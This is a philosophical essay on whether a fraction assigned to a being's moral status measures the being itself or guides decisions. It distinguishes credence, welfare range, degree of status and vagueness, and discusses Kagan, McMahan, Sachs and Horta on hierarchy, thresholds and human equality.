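# Is Graded Moral Status a Decision Weight or a Property of the Being?

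## What moral status is, and four things a number for it can mean

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Other people then have obligations about how to treat it, which come from what is good or bad for the being itself, whatever its usefulness to anyone else. "Moral standing" and "moral considerability" are common synonyms. The concept comes up in disputes about abortion, embryo research, farming, animal experiments, patients who will never regain consciousness and, more recently, artificial intelligence. People in these disputes often ask how much a being matters as well as whether it does, and some answer with a fraction of an adult human's importance.

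In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain the idea through cases. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason may act wrongly, but she wrongs only the people with a claim to it, whereas someone who harms a person for no reason wrongs that person. Their test case for animals is a wild bird that someone secretly beats to death. Nobody owns the bird and nobody else will ever find out, so no other person's property or feelings can explain why the beating is wrong. They conclude that the bird itself has moral status.

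DeGrazia had earlier given a three-part definition in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008). "X has moral status" means that moral agents have obligations regarding X, that X has interests, and that the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. A moral agent is anyone who can act rightly or wrongly, and a being has interests if things can go better or worse for it. The painting meets the first condition but not the second. Kant's view of animals shows why the third condition matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* reports his argument that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might train people to mistreat humans. On that view, people have obligations regarding dogs, and dogs may well have interests, but the obligations rest on the interests of humans, so dogs would lack moral status.

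Deciding which beings qualify under the definition also requires a status property, the feature that gives a being moral status. DeGrazia and Millum choose sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because they think only a being with such experiences has a point of view from which things can go well or badly. They argue that a plant needs water only in the way a car needs gas. Other philosophers have proposed rational autonomy, self-awareness, the capacity to care, or the potential to develop such abilities.

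Many of those more demanding proposals are meant to explain full moral status, the level people usually ascribe equally to all ordinary adult humans. Its main component, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it, even for the sake of several others like it. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly.

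### Four quantities that look alike

DeGrazia's definition contains no number. A fraction can come in at four different points, and it means something different at each.

A being's degree of moral status is how much its status makes its interests or rights count, apart from how large those interests are. Someone who gives a crab a status of 0.1 thinks its pain counts a tenth as much as a human pain of the same intensity and length. Theories that grade status this way differ on which capacities raise it.

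Interests can also be larger or smaller. A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can fare at a time, and researchers usually state it relative to a human's. The concept is central to *The Welfare Range Table*, part of a project by the research organization Rethink Priorities to compare ways of helping different species. In an illustration from the project, a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's. If a human's welfare can run from −50 to 50, the chicken's runs from −5 to 5. The smaller range limits how badly the chicken can fare at any moment, but it doesn't make a given amount of suffering count for less. If the two beings differ only in welfare range, a pain of −4, which both can feel, counts the same for each. If the chicken has a moral status of 0.1, its pain counts as −0.4. Someone could accept both fractions, and then the chicken's worst pain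 would count as −0.5, a hundredth of the human's −50.

Third, the number can express how confident someone is that the being has interests at all. Philosophers call this a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that crabs are sentient is as confident of it as they would be of drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, ties his own credences to bets. If somebody offered him 100-to-1 odds that no fish is conscious, he would take the other side, which means he puts the chance that at least one fish species is conscious above one in a hundred. He suggests settling such a bet by polling leading scientists forty years later.

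Credences enter into decisions through expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about. Suppose that a new way of storing live crabs would spare them 1,000 hours of pain if crabs can feel pain, and would do nothing for them if they cannot. At a credence of 0.1 that they can, the expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0, or 100 hours of pain spared. The actual figure is either 1,000 or zero, but the 100 is useful for comparing this option with others while the truth is unknown. An expected weight is likewise the credence that a being has the status property, multiplied by how much its interests would count if it did.

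The remaining possibility is that the word "sentient" fits some creatures only partly. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, argues that consciousness has borderline cases, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that a creature has experiences. He considers four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides what looks like a continuum between conscious and nonconscious systems, or consciousness is vague. He rejects the first three. Schwitzgebel's *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* points out that this sort of vagueness is common, giving baldness and greenness as examples. A fraction could then represent how close a creature comes to a clear case, with a rock at 0, an adult human at 1 and a crab at 0.1. This assumes more than Schwitzgebel argues, because borderline cases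 could exist without any scale on which to place them.

These quantities differ in whether they can exceed 1. A credence or a measure of closeness to a clear case cannot, but a welfare range can. Rethink Priorities gives 95th-percentile estimates of 1.149 for shrimp and 1.471 for octopuses, partly because some animals may have more moments of experience per second than humans do. Moral status might also exceed 1, although the term "full moral status" suggests a maximum. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, allows that there could be beings with a higher status than ordinary adult humans.

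Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees, and the usual names for the two sides come from Shelly Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. Unitarians hold that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Kagan defends the hierarchical view, on which equal interests can count unequally because their holders differ in moral status. Unitarians can still favor humans in many conflicts. DeGrazia and Millum, for example, think that confinement to a house usually harms a human more than a cat, since the human has plans and relationships that need more freedom. A unitarian would reject a moral status of 0.1 for a sentient crab, but could accept 0.1 as any of the other three kinds of number.

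### A crab at 0.1

Suppose that four analysts each write 0.1 next to the word "crab," each meaning a different one of these quantities, and that a new experiment then settles whether crabs feel pain. No real experiment has settled this, and DeGrazia and Millum described the evidence on crustaceans as mixed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch notes that proof of conscious experience in crabs and lobsters could support an argument that they have morally significant interests in avoiding suffering. For simplicity, assume that sentience is the status property and that a crab that feels no pain has no other good or bad feelings either.

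| What the 0.1 means | If crabs feel pain | If crabs do not feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that crabs are sentient | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Degree of moral status | Stays at 0.1 | Falls to 0 |
| Welfare range relative to a human's | Stays at 0.1 | Falls to 0 |
| Closeness to a clear case of sentience | 0.1 was a mistake; the figure is 1 | 0.1 was a mistake; the figure is 0 |

The analyst's credence must change whichever way the experiment comes out, because it measured her uncertainty, which the experiment removed. Before the experiment, she gave a one in ten chance to ending up at 1 and a nine in ten chance to ending up at 0, which averages to her starting credence of 0.1. The crab itself did not change. If she had told people that a crab matters a tenth as much as a human, and her credence then rose to 1, she would have to say either that the crab's importance rose tenfold that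 day or that her earlier statement was about her evidence.

The analyst who meant a degree of status has no such problem. She already assumed that crabs are sentient when she counted them for a tenth, so confirming this gives her no reason to raise the figure. She might raise it if crabs turned out to plan ahead and her theory tied status to mental sophistication. If crabs turned out not to be sentient, they would have no interests for her to weigh. She could still believe that they would count for a tenth if they were sentient, but that belief would not apply to any actual crab.

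Her figures change in the same way as those of the analyst who meant a welfare range, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two meanings, but one on the intensity of pain could. Suppose it showed that a crab's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's. If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, the welfare range would rise to 0.5. The degree of status would stay at 0.1, because a more accurate measure of a crab's pain does not by itself show whether equal pains in crabs and humans count equally. The exception is if the analyst's theory makes status depend partly on how much welfare a being is capable of.

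If crabs are borderline cases, the experiment cannot work as described, because there is no yes-or-no answer to find. Researchers could map every neuron and the 0.1 would not change, just as an exact count of the hairs on a man's head can leave it open whether he is bald. If the experiment does return a clear answer, the crab was never borderline, and the analyst who called it borderline was wrong. Her colleague with the credence of 0.1 was not wrong in that way, because a one-in-ten forecast of rain is not mistaken just because it rains.

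The difference also affects what the analysts should do next. If the 0.1 is a credence, a good experiment on whether crabs feel pain could be worth a lot of money, since it would show whether to spend heavily on crabs or nothing at all. If it is a degree of status and the analyst is already sure that crabs feel pain, she doesn't need the experiment.

Real figures are harder to sort than these, though Muehlhauser kept his quantities apart with unusual care. He gave the Gazami crab a 7% chance of being conscious in a sense he defined through human examples, and a 20% chance of being conscious in some way he would intuitively care about, which he took to be a slightly broader category. He treated moral weight separately and had barely studied it, but he suspected that crabs and insects, if conscious, might have several orders of magnitude less of it than most mammals. He also thought that the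 boundary of consciousness is probably fuzzy, like that of "life." His discussion of the crab therefore involved a credence, a weight and a vague concept, and he put numbers only on the credence.

Rethink Priorities gives crabs a median estimate of 0.023, with a 5th percentile of 0 and a 95th percentile of 0.414. It calls these figures welfare ranges, but it has already adjusted them for the probability that crabs are sentient. The experiment would therefore affect them differently from the welfare range in the table. Proof that crabs feel pain would raise the estimate, because it would no longer be discounted for doubt about whether they are sentient.

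Sometimes an author's wording conflates these quantities. In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) proposes duties toward AI systems that grow with the evidence that those systems are conscious. Her section on graduated moral status begins with the philosophical literature on degrees of status, then says that on graduated accounts different levels of evidence correspond to different obligations. She presents this as a way to treat beings whose status is "uncertain or intermediate," but those are different conditions. We might be certain that one AI system has very faint experiences, and think that another has a one-in-ten chance of suffering as intensely as a human does. A single scale could put both at the same level, although further research might move the second to the top or bottom and leave the first where it was.

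Anyone who sees a fraction assigned to a crab, a fetus or an AI system therefore needs to know which of the four quantities, or which mixture of them, it represents, and whether it describes the being or guides a choice. A fraction that describes the crab is correct or incorrect regardless of who is deciding and what they know, whereas the right fraction for guiding a choice can change even if the crab doesn't. Defenders of degrees of moral status answer both questions most directly, since they take the fraction to measure how much the being itself counts.

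## The view that beings have moral status to different degrees

Defenders of degrees of moral status think a being's status depends on its own properties, such as its abilities to feel, plan and choose, and that some beings have more of these properties than others. On this view, a dolphin may have a higher status than a mouse whether or not anyone thinks so.

### Why status might be a fact about the being

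Many people already treat human equality as a fact of this kind. Slave-owning societies assigned enslaved people a lower moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* argues that these societies should have treated all ordinary adults as equals because ordinary adults are in fact equals. If status depended on what a society believed, the slave owners could not have been mistaken about the status of the people they enslaved.

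In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a "superchimp" that gains the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Intuitively, it now has the same moral status as the child. Its species has not changed, which suggests that its moral status changed because its mental abilities did.

But a unitarian could explain the superchimp's better treatment by the fact that it also has more to lose than it did before. A similar problem affects the lifeboat case that DeGrazia (1991) gave in *Response*. He thought that denying differences in status had "fairly staggering implications," such as that we have no more reason to save a person from drowning than to save a trout. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McMahan and Peter Singer both think death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. If so, the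 person's larger loss could justify saving her over the trout even if they had equal status.

Shelly Kagan's argument in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the book that *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* summarizes, doesn't depend on who loses more. Suppose that a struggling human has a well-being of 30 and a thriving mouse, whose life is much simpler, has a well-being of 3. Egalitarians want to reduce inequalities in well-being. If the mouse has the same moral status as the human, they should help the mouse first, even though it is doing very well for a mouse. Since most animals have less well-being than most humans, we would have to spend most of our resources on animals, which Kagan finds absurd. He argues that the same result follows if we give priority to the worse off, try to bring everyone up to a sufficient level, or distribute well-being according to desert. He concludes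 that animals have a weaker claim because their status is lower.

Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, considers this Kagan's strongest argument but distrusts the intuition behind it. An emperor in ancient China would also have found it absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Powerful people tend to confuse what benefits them with what is right, and Ouyang expects this bias to be worse toward animals, because humans have more power over them and find it harder to notice or share their feelings. Oppressed people can also correct their rulers by protesting or rebelling, but animals cannot. Sebo (2019) similarly worries about Kagan's reliance on simple, idealized cases, because he expects our intuitions about them to be deeply speciesist.

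Kagan could reply that a biased judge is sometimes right, and that people share his intuition even when they have nothing to lose. If a trustee had to spend someone else's money on either the struggling human or the thriving mouse, many people would still tell her to help the human. The trustee has no financial interest in the choice, but she still has sympathy for her own species, so the example answers only part of the objection. Ouyang does not claim to have shown that we should redistribute most of our resources to animals. His criticism weakens Kagan's argument without establishing that humans and animals have equal status.

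Wendler (2023) challenges this view more directly in *Life without degrees of moral status*. Degrees of status require properties that enhance status, and he argues that there are none. He questions whether it is worse to kill humans than animals, whether pain is worse in humans, and whether respect applies only to humans. He also points out that if status came in degrees, robots or genetically enhanced people might become so much more important than the rest of us that they could be justified in caging, experimenting on and eating us.

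That prospect is alarming, but it doesn't show that moral status has no degrees, and it wouldn't arise if status stopped rising once a being became a person. It is harder to name a property that raises status. The best candidate is probably agency, which in Kagan's theory means having preferences about how one's own life goes. An agent has a will that others can respect or override, and Kagan thinks that beings with more autonomy have stronger rights. This is plausible for rights against interference but less so for pain, because it is hard to see why the ability to plan a career should make an equally intense headache matter more. Delon accepts that our obligations can vary with an animal's capacity for welfare, but he thinks it is double counting to let that capacity also determine how much the animal's interests count.

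### What rises, and what a higher status brings

Anyone who thinks moral status comes in degrees has to say how it depends on the relevant capacity. On a scalar conception, any increase in the capacity raises a being's status. On a threshold conception, reaching a certain level of the capacity makes a significant difference to status. We can describe both by dividing the scale of capacity into ranges. In a scalar range, beings with more of the capacity have a higher status, while in a non-scalar range all beings have the same status. A scalar conception has one scalar range covering the whole scale. A threshold conception has two or more ranges, each of which can be scalar or non-scalar.

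On a hypothetical scale of psychological capacity from 0 to 10, a mouse scores 1, a dolphin 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult human 10. If a being's moral status equals its capacity below 5 and is 10 from 5 upward, then status is scalar only below 5. The mouse has a status of 1, the dolphin 4, and the child and the adult 10 each, so the dolphin counts 0.4 times as much as an adult.

Many philosophers accept some version of the view that moral status rises up to a threshold and then levels off. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, describes a common principle on which a being's status is proportional to its relevant properties until they reach a threshold. DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* discusses a similar possibility, in which status rises steadily and levels off where personhood begins.

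A higher moral status can give others a stronger reason to protect a being's rights and interests. A mouse and a child both have an interest in avoiding injury, for example, but the child's might count for more. A higher status can also protect more of a being's rights and interests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a moral presumption against causing a chicken pain but not against killing it.

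These two differences need not go together. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum give equal weight to comparable interests but assign different rights to different beings. Persons have rights that forbid others to sacrifice them for the greater good. Beings with some awareness of themselves over time, but without a life story of their own, have rights that are easier to override, and sentient beings without self-awareness have no rights. So a dog's pain could count as much as a person's, even though the person had much stronger protection against being used in a medical experiment. If one being had rights that were harder to override and another had weightier reasons in its favor, there might be no answer to which had the higher status overall.

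The reasons to protect a being of higher status can take priority in three ways:

- **Weighted priority** makes them count for more without making them decisive. With a status of 0.4 relative to an adult, a dolphin should come first whenever the harm it faces is more than two and a half times as large as the adult's.
- **Lexical priority** makes them win every time, as "aardvark" comes before "abacus" in a dictionary whatever the later letters are. No harm to any number of dolphins could outweigh a harm to the adult.
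- **Exclusionary priority** removes the competing reasons from consideration. If the adult has a right that no one may override for the greater good, benefits to dolphins do not count in favor of violating it at all.

Only weighted priority can be represented by a fraction. If each dolphin counts for any fixed amount above zero, however small, enough dolphins will outweigh one human. Lexical priority rules this out, and exclusionary priority forbids adding up the dolphins' interests at all.

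Lexical priority seems to give too much importance to a tiny difference in capacity at the threshold. A defender could try to avoid this by using three levels. Beings would have only weighted priority over those one level below, but those at the top would have lexical priority over those at the bottom. However, if enough bottom-level harms outweigh one middle-level harm, and enough middle-level harms outweigh one top-level harm, then enough bottom-level harms should outweigh one top-level harm. To keep lexical priority, the defender would have to deny either that harms add up in this way or that outweighing is transitive.

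In McMahan's 2002 theory, beings on either side of a "threshold of respect" have different protections. Below it, how wrong it is to kill a being depends only on that being's interests. Above it, all individuals have equal worth, and wrongful killings are equally wrong however much the victims had to lose, so wrongfully killing a 90-year-old is as wrong as wrongfully killing a 20-year-old. McMahan calls this the equal wrongness thesis. On this theory, a single fraction would misdescribe the difference between a dolphin and an adult human, because the adult has a kind of protection that the dolphin lacks.

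### The problem of human equality

Adults differ in memory, self-control, foresight and every other capacity that philosophers have proposed as the basis of full moral status. If status keeps rising with capacity, adults differ in status too. If it levels off, defenders of the view have to explain why it does so at that particular point. The fourth column of the table shows the profile described above, and the columns on either side show alternatives.

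| Being | Capacity | Status if it keeps rising | Status if it jumps a lot at 5, then levels off | Status if it jumps a little at 5, then levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-year-old child | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Adult human | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

If status keeps rising with capacity, the child counts for 0.6 of an adult, and an adult with a capacity of 9 counts for 0.9 of one with a capacity of 10. Hardly anyone accepts this. Christiano (2014) grounds equality in the fact that persons are rational and ends with a dilemma about unequal rationality. One option he describes is to accept some inequality of status while preserving equality in another respect.

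A theory could instead give equal status to every being with any amount of the property. The philosopher Richard Arneson tests this idea by imagining a creature that makes only three decisions in its life, one per decade, such as to have lunch now. If any capacity to set goals is enough for full moral status, this creature has the same status as an adult human.

Most egalitarians therefore want a threshold well above the minimum. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) lists seven objections to his own earlier theory, which had such a threshold. Three of them apply to almost any threshold. First, if a capacity matters so much up to a certain point, it is strange that having more of it should then make no difference. Second, every adult crossed the threshold in childhood, but children's minds develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that each of us suddenly became everyone else's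 equal. Third, a threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees, while one high enough to exclude all animals will also exclude young children and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities.

Some philosophers try to include all humans by appealing to a natural tendency to develop rationality, which even humans with severe disabilities are supposed to have. McMahan replies that a human fetus could lack the genes that a brain needs for rational thought. Gene therapy might supply them, but in principle it might do the same for a kitten, and nobody thinks this makes an ordinary kitten our equal. Kagan proposes instead that a being must be sentient or an agent now to have any status, but that abilities it could have had can raise its status. On this view, a man left cognitively impaired by a car accident ten years ago has a somewhat higher status because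 of the abilities he would otherwise have. Lloyd, in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, argues that the most natural justification for this proposal faces serious challenges.

McMahan's 2008 paper also suggests replacing the single threshold with two. Beings below the lower threshold have no protection against being sacrificed for the greater good, while those above the upper one are equals and have the strongest protection. Between the two, protection grows with psychological capacity. Sacrificing a being just above the lower threshold would be justified if it prevented a slightly greater harm to others, whereas a being just below the upper one would be almost as well protected as a person. Children would then approach equality gradually, while some animals and some humans with severe disabilities would remain between the thresholds.

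This makes the change at the upper threshold much smaller but creates a new difficulty. Suppose we could save many beings just below the upper threshold by sacrificing one person just above it. If the threshold protects the person no matter how many beings we could save, a tiny difference in capacity has an enormous effect. If it doesn't, people above the threshold lack the special security it was meant to give them. The person just above it is supposed to have the same status as the most capable person alive, so a theory that let us sacrifice him would let us sacrifice anyone.

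Another option is to drop the upper threshold and let protection keep increasing with capacity. McMahan calls this view elitist and "profoundly counterintuitive," and he warns that people would abuse it even if it were true. He finds it almost unthinkable to give up the belief in equality, but he also doubts that anyone has justified that belief.

### A smaller jump

A common response to the problem is that the threshold is merely vague, like the line between short and tall people. A 2025 paper, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, rejects this response for two reasons. First, the vague zone must have boundaries, or it would cover the whole scale, and these boundaries are as hard to justify as a sharp line. Second, vagueness is harder to accept when so much depends on the answer. Chemistry can explain why water freezes at 0°C and not at 1°C, but nothing comparable explains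 why full moral status should begin at a capacity of 5.

The paper accepts that theories of status need thresholds and that these are arbitrary, and concludes that the thresholds should matter less. On its "moderate discontinuity view," beings close to the threshold but on opposite sides of it can differ only moderately in status. Large differences have to come from a being's distance from the threshold. In one version, shown in the last column of the table, the child's interests count 1.5 times as much as the dolphin's, compared with 2.5 times in the previous column. In another version, there is no jump, and status stops rising at the threshold.

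This creates a dilemma for people who believe that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals. If the child can count only slightly more than the dolphin, and the adult and child are equals, then the adult can count only slightly more than the dolphin too. The paper keeps human equality and gives up the claim that persons are far superior. It concludes that minor medical advances or entertainment could not justify harming dolphins or great apes.

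The argument is strong for dolphins and apes, if they really are close to the threshold, but it doesn't extend to all animals. In the last column, an adult still counts six times as much as a mouse, so someone who believes in human equality could accept the moderate view and still give humans strong priority over mice, and perhaps over most other species. The dilemma also depends on where beings fall on the scale. If every animal scored below 2 and every person above 8, status could rise steeply between those scores, and persons could be equal to one another while having far higher status than animals.

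The paper calls a threshold arbitrary when we lack sufficient justification for placing it at one level rather than another. This raises a further problem if status is a fact about the being, because our inability to justify a boundary doesn't show that there is no boundary, or that it makes only a small difference. If we cannot tell whether the true threshold is at 4, 5 or 6, we are uncertain about the dolphin's status, but this uncertainty doesn't bring the dolphin's actual status closer to the child's. The paper's answer would be that even someone who knew everything about dolphins and children would have no reason to choose 5. That is convincing if moral facts always have explanations, but a philosopher who thinks that some moral facts have none could keep the large jump in status.

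The moderate view also leaves McMahan's first objection unanswered. In the last column, the difference between 1 and 4 quadruples a being's status, while the larger difference between 6 and 10 has no effect. The paper treats this as a separate problem. A smaller jump does not solve it, because the objection concerns the flat part of the profile.

### Kagan's broad levels

Kagan's theory has no threshold above which everyone has equal status, so he needs another way to avoid giving adults unequal status. Ouyang calls this the problem of normal variation. If the only difference between two adults is that one has a worse memory, the theory seems to give that person a lower status. One solution is to say that the differences in status between adults are real but too small to matter in practice. Kagan concedes that most people would still object. They believe that adults are equals, not just that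 we should act as if they were.

He prefers a solution he calls practical realism. Moral rules should suit the people who have to follow them, and human beings could not recognize thousands of levels of status or reliably act on them. The right system therefore has only a few broad levels, and differences in capacity within a level do not affect status. Ordinary adults would probably all be at the same level.

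The differences in capacity are facts about the beings, but the number and width of the levels depend on what human decision-makers can manage. In effect, Kagan adds a decision device to a theory of real degrees. Yet he insists that the broad levels are the literal truth about status and not a convenient fiction. His model is a form of rule consequentialism, the theory that right actions are those that follow the rules with the best consequences. A rule too complicated for people to follow would not have the best consequences, so it would not be the correct rule for them.

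This also changes the problem of arbitrary boundaries. A voting age of 18 doesn't need a deep explanation, because society needs a clear rule and several ages would work. Kagan could defend the boundaries between his steps in the same way. But *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues against basing moral status on social conventions, because they can entrench prejudice against animals or people with disabilities.

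Ouyang raises a different objection. Imagine aliens who can distinguish more than 100,000 levels of status. They notice that Peter, an ordinary man, has slightly better cognitive capacities than Luka, another ordinary man. By human standards both men have a status of 1, but by alien standards Peter has 1.1 and Luka has 1. A doctor can save only one of them. Before any adjustment for status, Peter's continued life has a value of 1 and Luka's has a value of 1.05. On the human system the doctor should save Luka, since 1.05 is more than 1. On the alien system she should save Peter, since 1 × 1.1 is more than 1.05. If both systems are literally true, Peter has two different statuses and the doctor gets contradictory instructions. Ouyang adds that humans might one day become as discerning as the aliens, and the inequality among adults would then return.

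Kagan's best defense is to treat status as what a particular kind of agent owes to a being. A lifeguard and a man who cannot swim can have different duties toward the same drowning child without contradiction. Humans and aliens could likewise have different duties toward Peter and Luka, and the doctor should follow the system for her own kind. But Kagan began by saying that a being's status depends only on its own properties, and as Ouyang points out, practical realism makes it depend partly on the minds of others. A crab's level of 0.1 on such a system would reflect both what crabs are like and how finely humans can sort animals.

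## The view that moral status is shorthand and adds no further fact

Kagan and McMahan disagree about how moral status depends on a being's capacities, but both treat status as something a being has. Other philosophers doubt this. A crab has a nervous system, perhaps feels pain, and perhaps has a claim on us not to cause that pain. These philosophers think that once we have listed all this, the phrase "moral status" adds nothing to the description. If they are right, a status of 0.1 cannot measure an additional feature of the crab.

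On this view, moral status is not a "further fact" about a being. By comparison, someone who knows that both of a child's parents have died learns nothing more about her by hearing that she is an orphan. "Orphan" is a true and useful description, but it doesn't name an extra feature of the child. Philosophers disagree about whether "has moral status" works the same way and, if it does, whether we should keep using it.

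### Status talk on three readings

Sachs (2011), in *The Status of Moral Status*, argues that we should give up the term "moral status". He asks whether it helps answer questions in the ethics of marginal cases, which concerns beings that lack some of the abilities of a typical adult human. He considers three possibilities: moral status is no further fact about a being, it is a further fact, or people who ascribe it are expressing an attitude. In each case, he concludes that other words would convey the same thing more clearly.

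If status is no further fact, then "dogs have moral status" is short for something like DeGrazia's definition in terms of interests and obligations. The longer version raises the question of which obligations and interests are meant. Someone who says that a fetus has "partial moral status" might mean that killing it requires a weighty justification, or that its pain matters but its death does not. Only the first meaning implies that an abortion that causes no pain requires a weighty justification.

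The shorthand can also make an argument look stronger than it is. In *Scepticism about moral superiority*, Ball and Sachs (2019) discuss the argument that humans are intellectually superior to animals, are therefore morally superior to them, and may therefore kill them and destroy their habitats. If "morally superior" is defined so that one being is superior to another if it is permitted to kill it, the middle step only states the conclusion in advance. Without that step, the argument moves directly from a fact about intelligence to a permission to kill. Ball and Sachs reject this inference because it derives a moral conclusion from purely non-moral premises.

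A defender of hierarchy could repair the argument by adding a moral premise, such as that the interests of more intelligent beings count for more. She would have to defend that premise, but she could state it without mentioning status. This supports Sachs's complaint, since talk of status had obscured the most controversial part of the argument.

If status is instead a further fact, it is a quality that a being has in addition to its feelings and abilities, and Ball and Sachs ask what that quality could be. When we call one car superior to another, we can say that it accelerates faster or costs less. Moral superiority would need a quality that comes in degrees and determines how we must treat whoever has it. They find one candidate in the "Great Chain of Being," an old picture of how God ordered nature. The quality might be how much God loves each creature. Few philosophers would now accept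 the theology, and even if they did, intelligence would matter only if God loved creatures in proportion to it.

A separate quality of moral status would also not help us decide what to do. Hardly anyone thinks two crabs could be identical in every nerve, feeling and relationship, yet one have a status of 0.1 and the other 0.2. If a crab's other properties completely determine its status, we can discover the status only by examining those properties and working out what they require of us, and by then we already know how to treat the crab.

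The philosopher Ingmar Persson reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 conference talk. He calls something morally significant if it provides a moral reason in itself, and he thinks moral significance is more basic than status. For example, we might have a moral reason to bring happy beings into existence, but merely possible beings have no status because they don't exist. He also argues that status would be a strange property. We expect a being to keep its status wherever it goes. Yet if someone permanently banished sentient beings to a planet where they could never be conscious, Persson thinks they would be as good as dead and would lose their moral status, even if nothing inside them had changed.

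He also worries that there would be too many degrees. No two humans have exactly the same mental abilities, so if those abilities determined status, he would expect something like 46 billion levels, not 46. That is a problem for anyone who wants to sort beings into a few groups, but less of a problem for an analyst who wants a number, because we can measure lengths and weights even though they also vary endlessly.

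Sachs's third reading is expressivist. Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes, such as concern or disapproval, and do not primarily describe facts. "Crabs have moral status" might then express a readiness to take crabs' interests into account. Here too, a plainer statement, such as "I care what happens to crabs for their own sake," makes the speaker's attitude clearer. On this reading, 0.1 might represent the strength of the speaker's concern, although it is hard to say what a credence in an attitude could be.

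Arruda (2019), in *Why Moral Status Matters for Metaethics*, thinks that moral status causes trouble for quasi-realism, a sophisticated form of expressivism that begins with attitudes and tries to justify ordinary talk of moral truth. People persistently disagree about what constitutes moral status, and Arruda argues that quasi-realists cannot explain status in a way that is consistent with this disagreement. She thinks that naturalist moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist and are natural facts, can do so. If she is right, there may well be facts about moral status, but they need not be further facts. A naturalist could say that having moral status consists in being sentient, which would return us to the first reading.

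None of this shows that equal interests count equally. Persson suggests replacing talk of higher status with the claim that benefiting and harming some beings is morally more significant than benefiting and harming others. Kagan could accept that wording and keep his hierarchy. Without using the word "status," he could say that a human's pain gives us ten times as strong a reason to act as an equally intense pain in a mouse. Ruling out such multipliers requires a separate argument against unequal consideration.

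### Trivial or implausible

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* cites the philosopher Oscar Horta, alongside Sachs, as a critic of status talk who thinks it can distort our understanding of how to treat particular individuals. Horta's argument is a dilemma about what the term "moral status" adds.

One option is to say that a being has moral status if its interests deserve consideration, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration. The term "moral status" then adds nothing to the principle of equal consideration. It is also confusing, because people usually think of statuses as ranks, as in the British peerage, where an earl outranks a viscount. A reader who learns that crabs "have moral status" may reasonably wonder where they rank, although this use of the term involves no ranking.

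Some philosophers instead identify status with a being's capacity for well-being or its interest in staying alive. Beings do differ in these respects, but Horta considers the differences arbitrary and irrelevant as general criteria. A wider welfare range, for instance, doesn't make a given pain worse.

The remaining option is to use status to justify giving unequal weight to equal interests, which Horta thinks has implausible results. He argues that if human interests count for more because human cognitive capacities are so valuable, then exercising those capacities should take priority over well-being. The view would then imply that a woman who would be much happier gardening should spend her weekends on logic puzzles. A hierarchical philosopher could reply that a capacity can affect how much someone's interests count without being the thing we should promote. Being a citizen gives someone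 a vote, for instance, but it doesn't follow that she should spend as much time as possible on civic activities.

Horta also argues that graded status makes "status monsters" possible. The name recalls Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it everything. A status monster need not be happier or suffer more than we do, but its capacities are so far above ours that its interests outweigh everyone else's combined. Suppose it has a status of 10 million, compared with 1 for a human, and it has a mild headache of size 1. Curing the headache would be worth 10 million, while relieving 99,999 people of agonies of size 100 each would be worth only 9,999,900. Graded status would therefore imply that we should cure the headache.

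The problem would remain even if there were many such monsters, because any one of them would still outweigh all of us, though they would be one another's equals. If "full" moral status means the highest possible level, the monsters would have it and ordinary adult humans would have only a small fraction of it.

A theory on which status levels off at personhood avoids this result. But unitarians face a monster too. If a being could have headaches 10 million times as intense as ours, equal consideration would also require us to cure one of its headaches before relieving the 99,999 people. Many people will find this easier to accept, because that being would at least be suffering more than all those people put together. Still, the possibility of monsters is a stronger objection to unlimited weights than to unequal ones.

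Delon shows how someone can accept degrees of moral status without accepting a multiplier. He holds that a being's moral status consists in the treatment that moral agents owe it. We may have stronger reasons to protect one animal than another because its interests are stronger, more complex or more numerous. He considers this compatible with equal consideration, and says that even Peter Singer has a hierarchical theory in this sense.

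Suppose that a month in a small tank lowers a crab's well-being by 2 units, while similar confinement lowers a human's by 20. Our reason to spare the crab is then a tenth as strong as our reason to spare the human, and we could call this a status of 0.1. But the 0.1 comes from comparing the two harms, so multiplying the crab's 2 units by 0.1 as well would be the double counting that Delon objects to in Kagan's theory.

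### Whether a useful word names a property

DeGrazia and Millum concede in *Moral Status* that we could say everything we want to about moral status in terms of interests, obligations and the basis for those obligations. They keep the term because one short claim can replace three, and because it captures the general idea that a being matters inherently, apart from its usefulness to others. They don't think talk of rights could replace it, since on their theory some beings with moral status have no rights.

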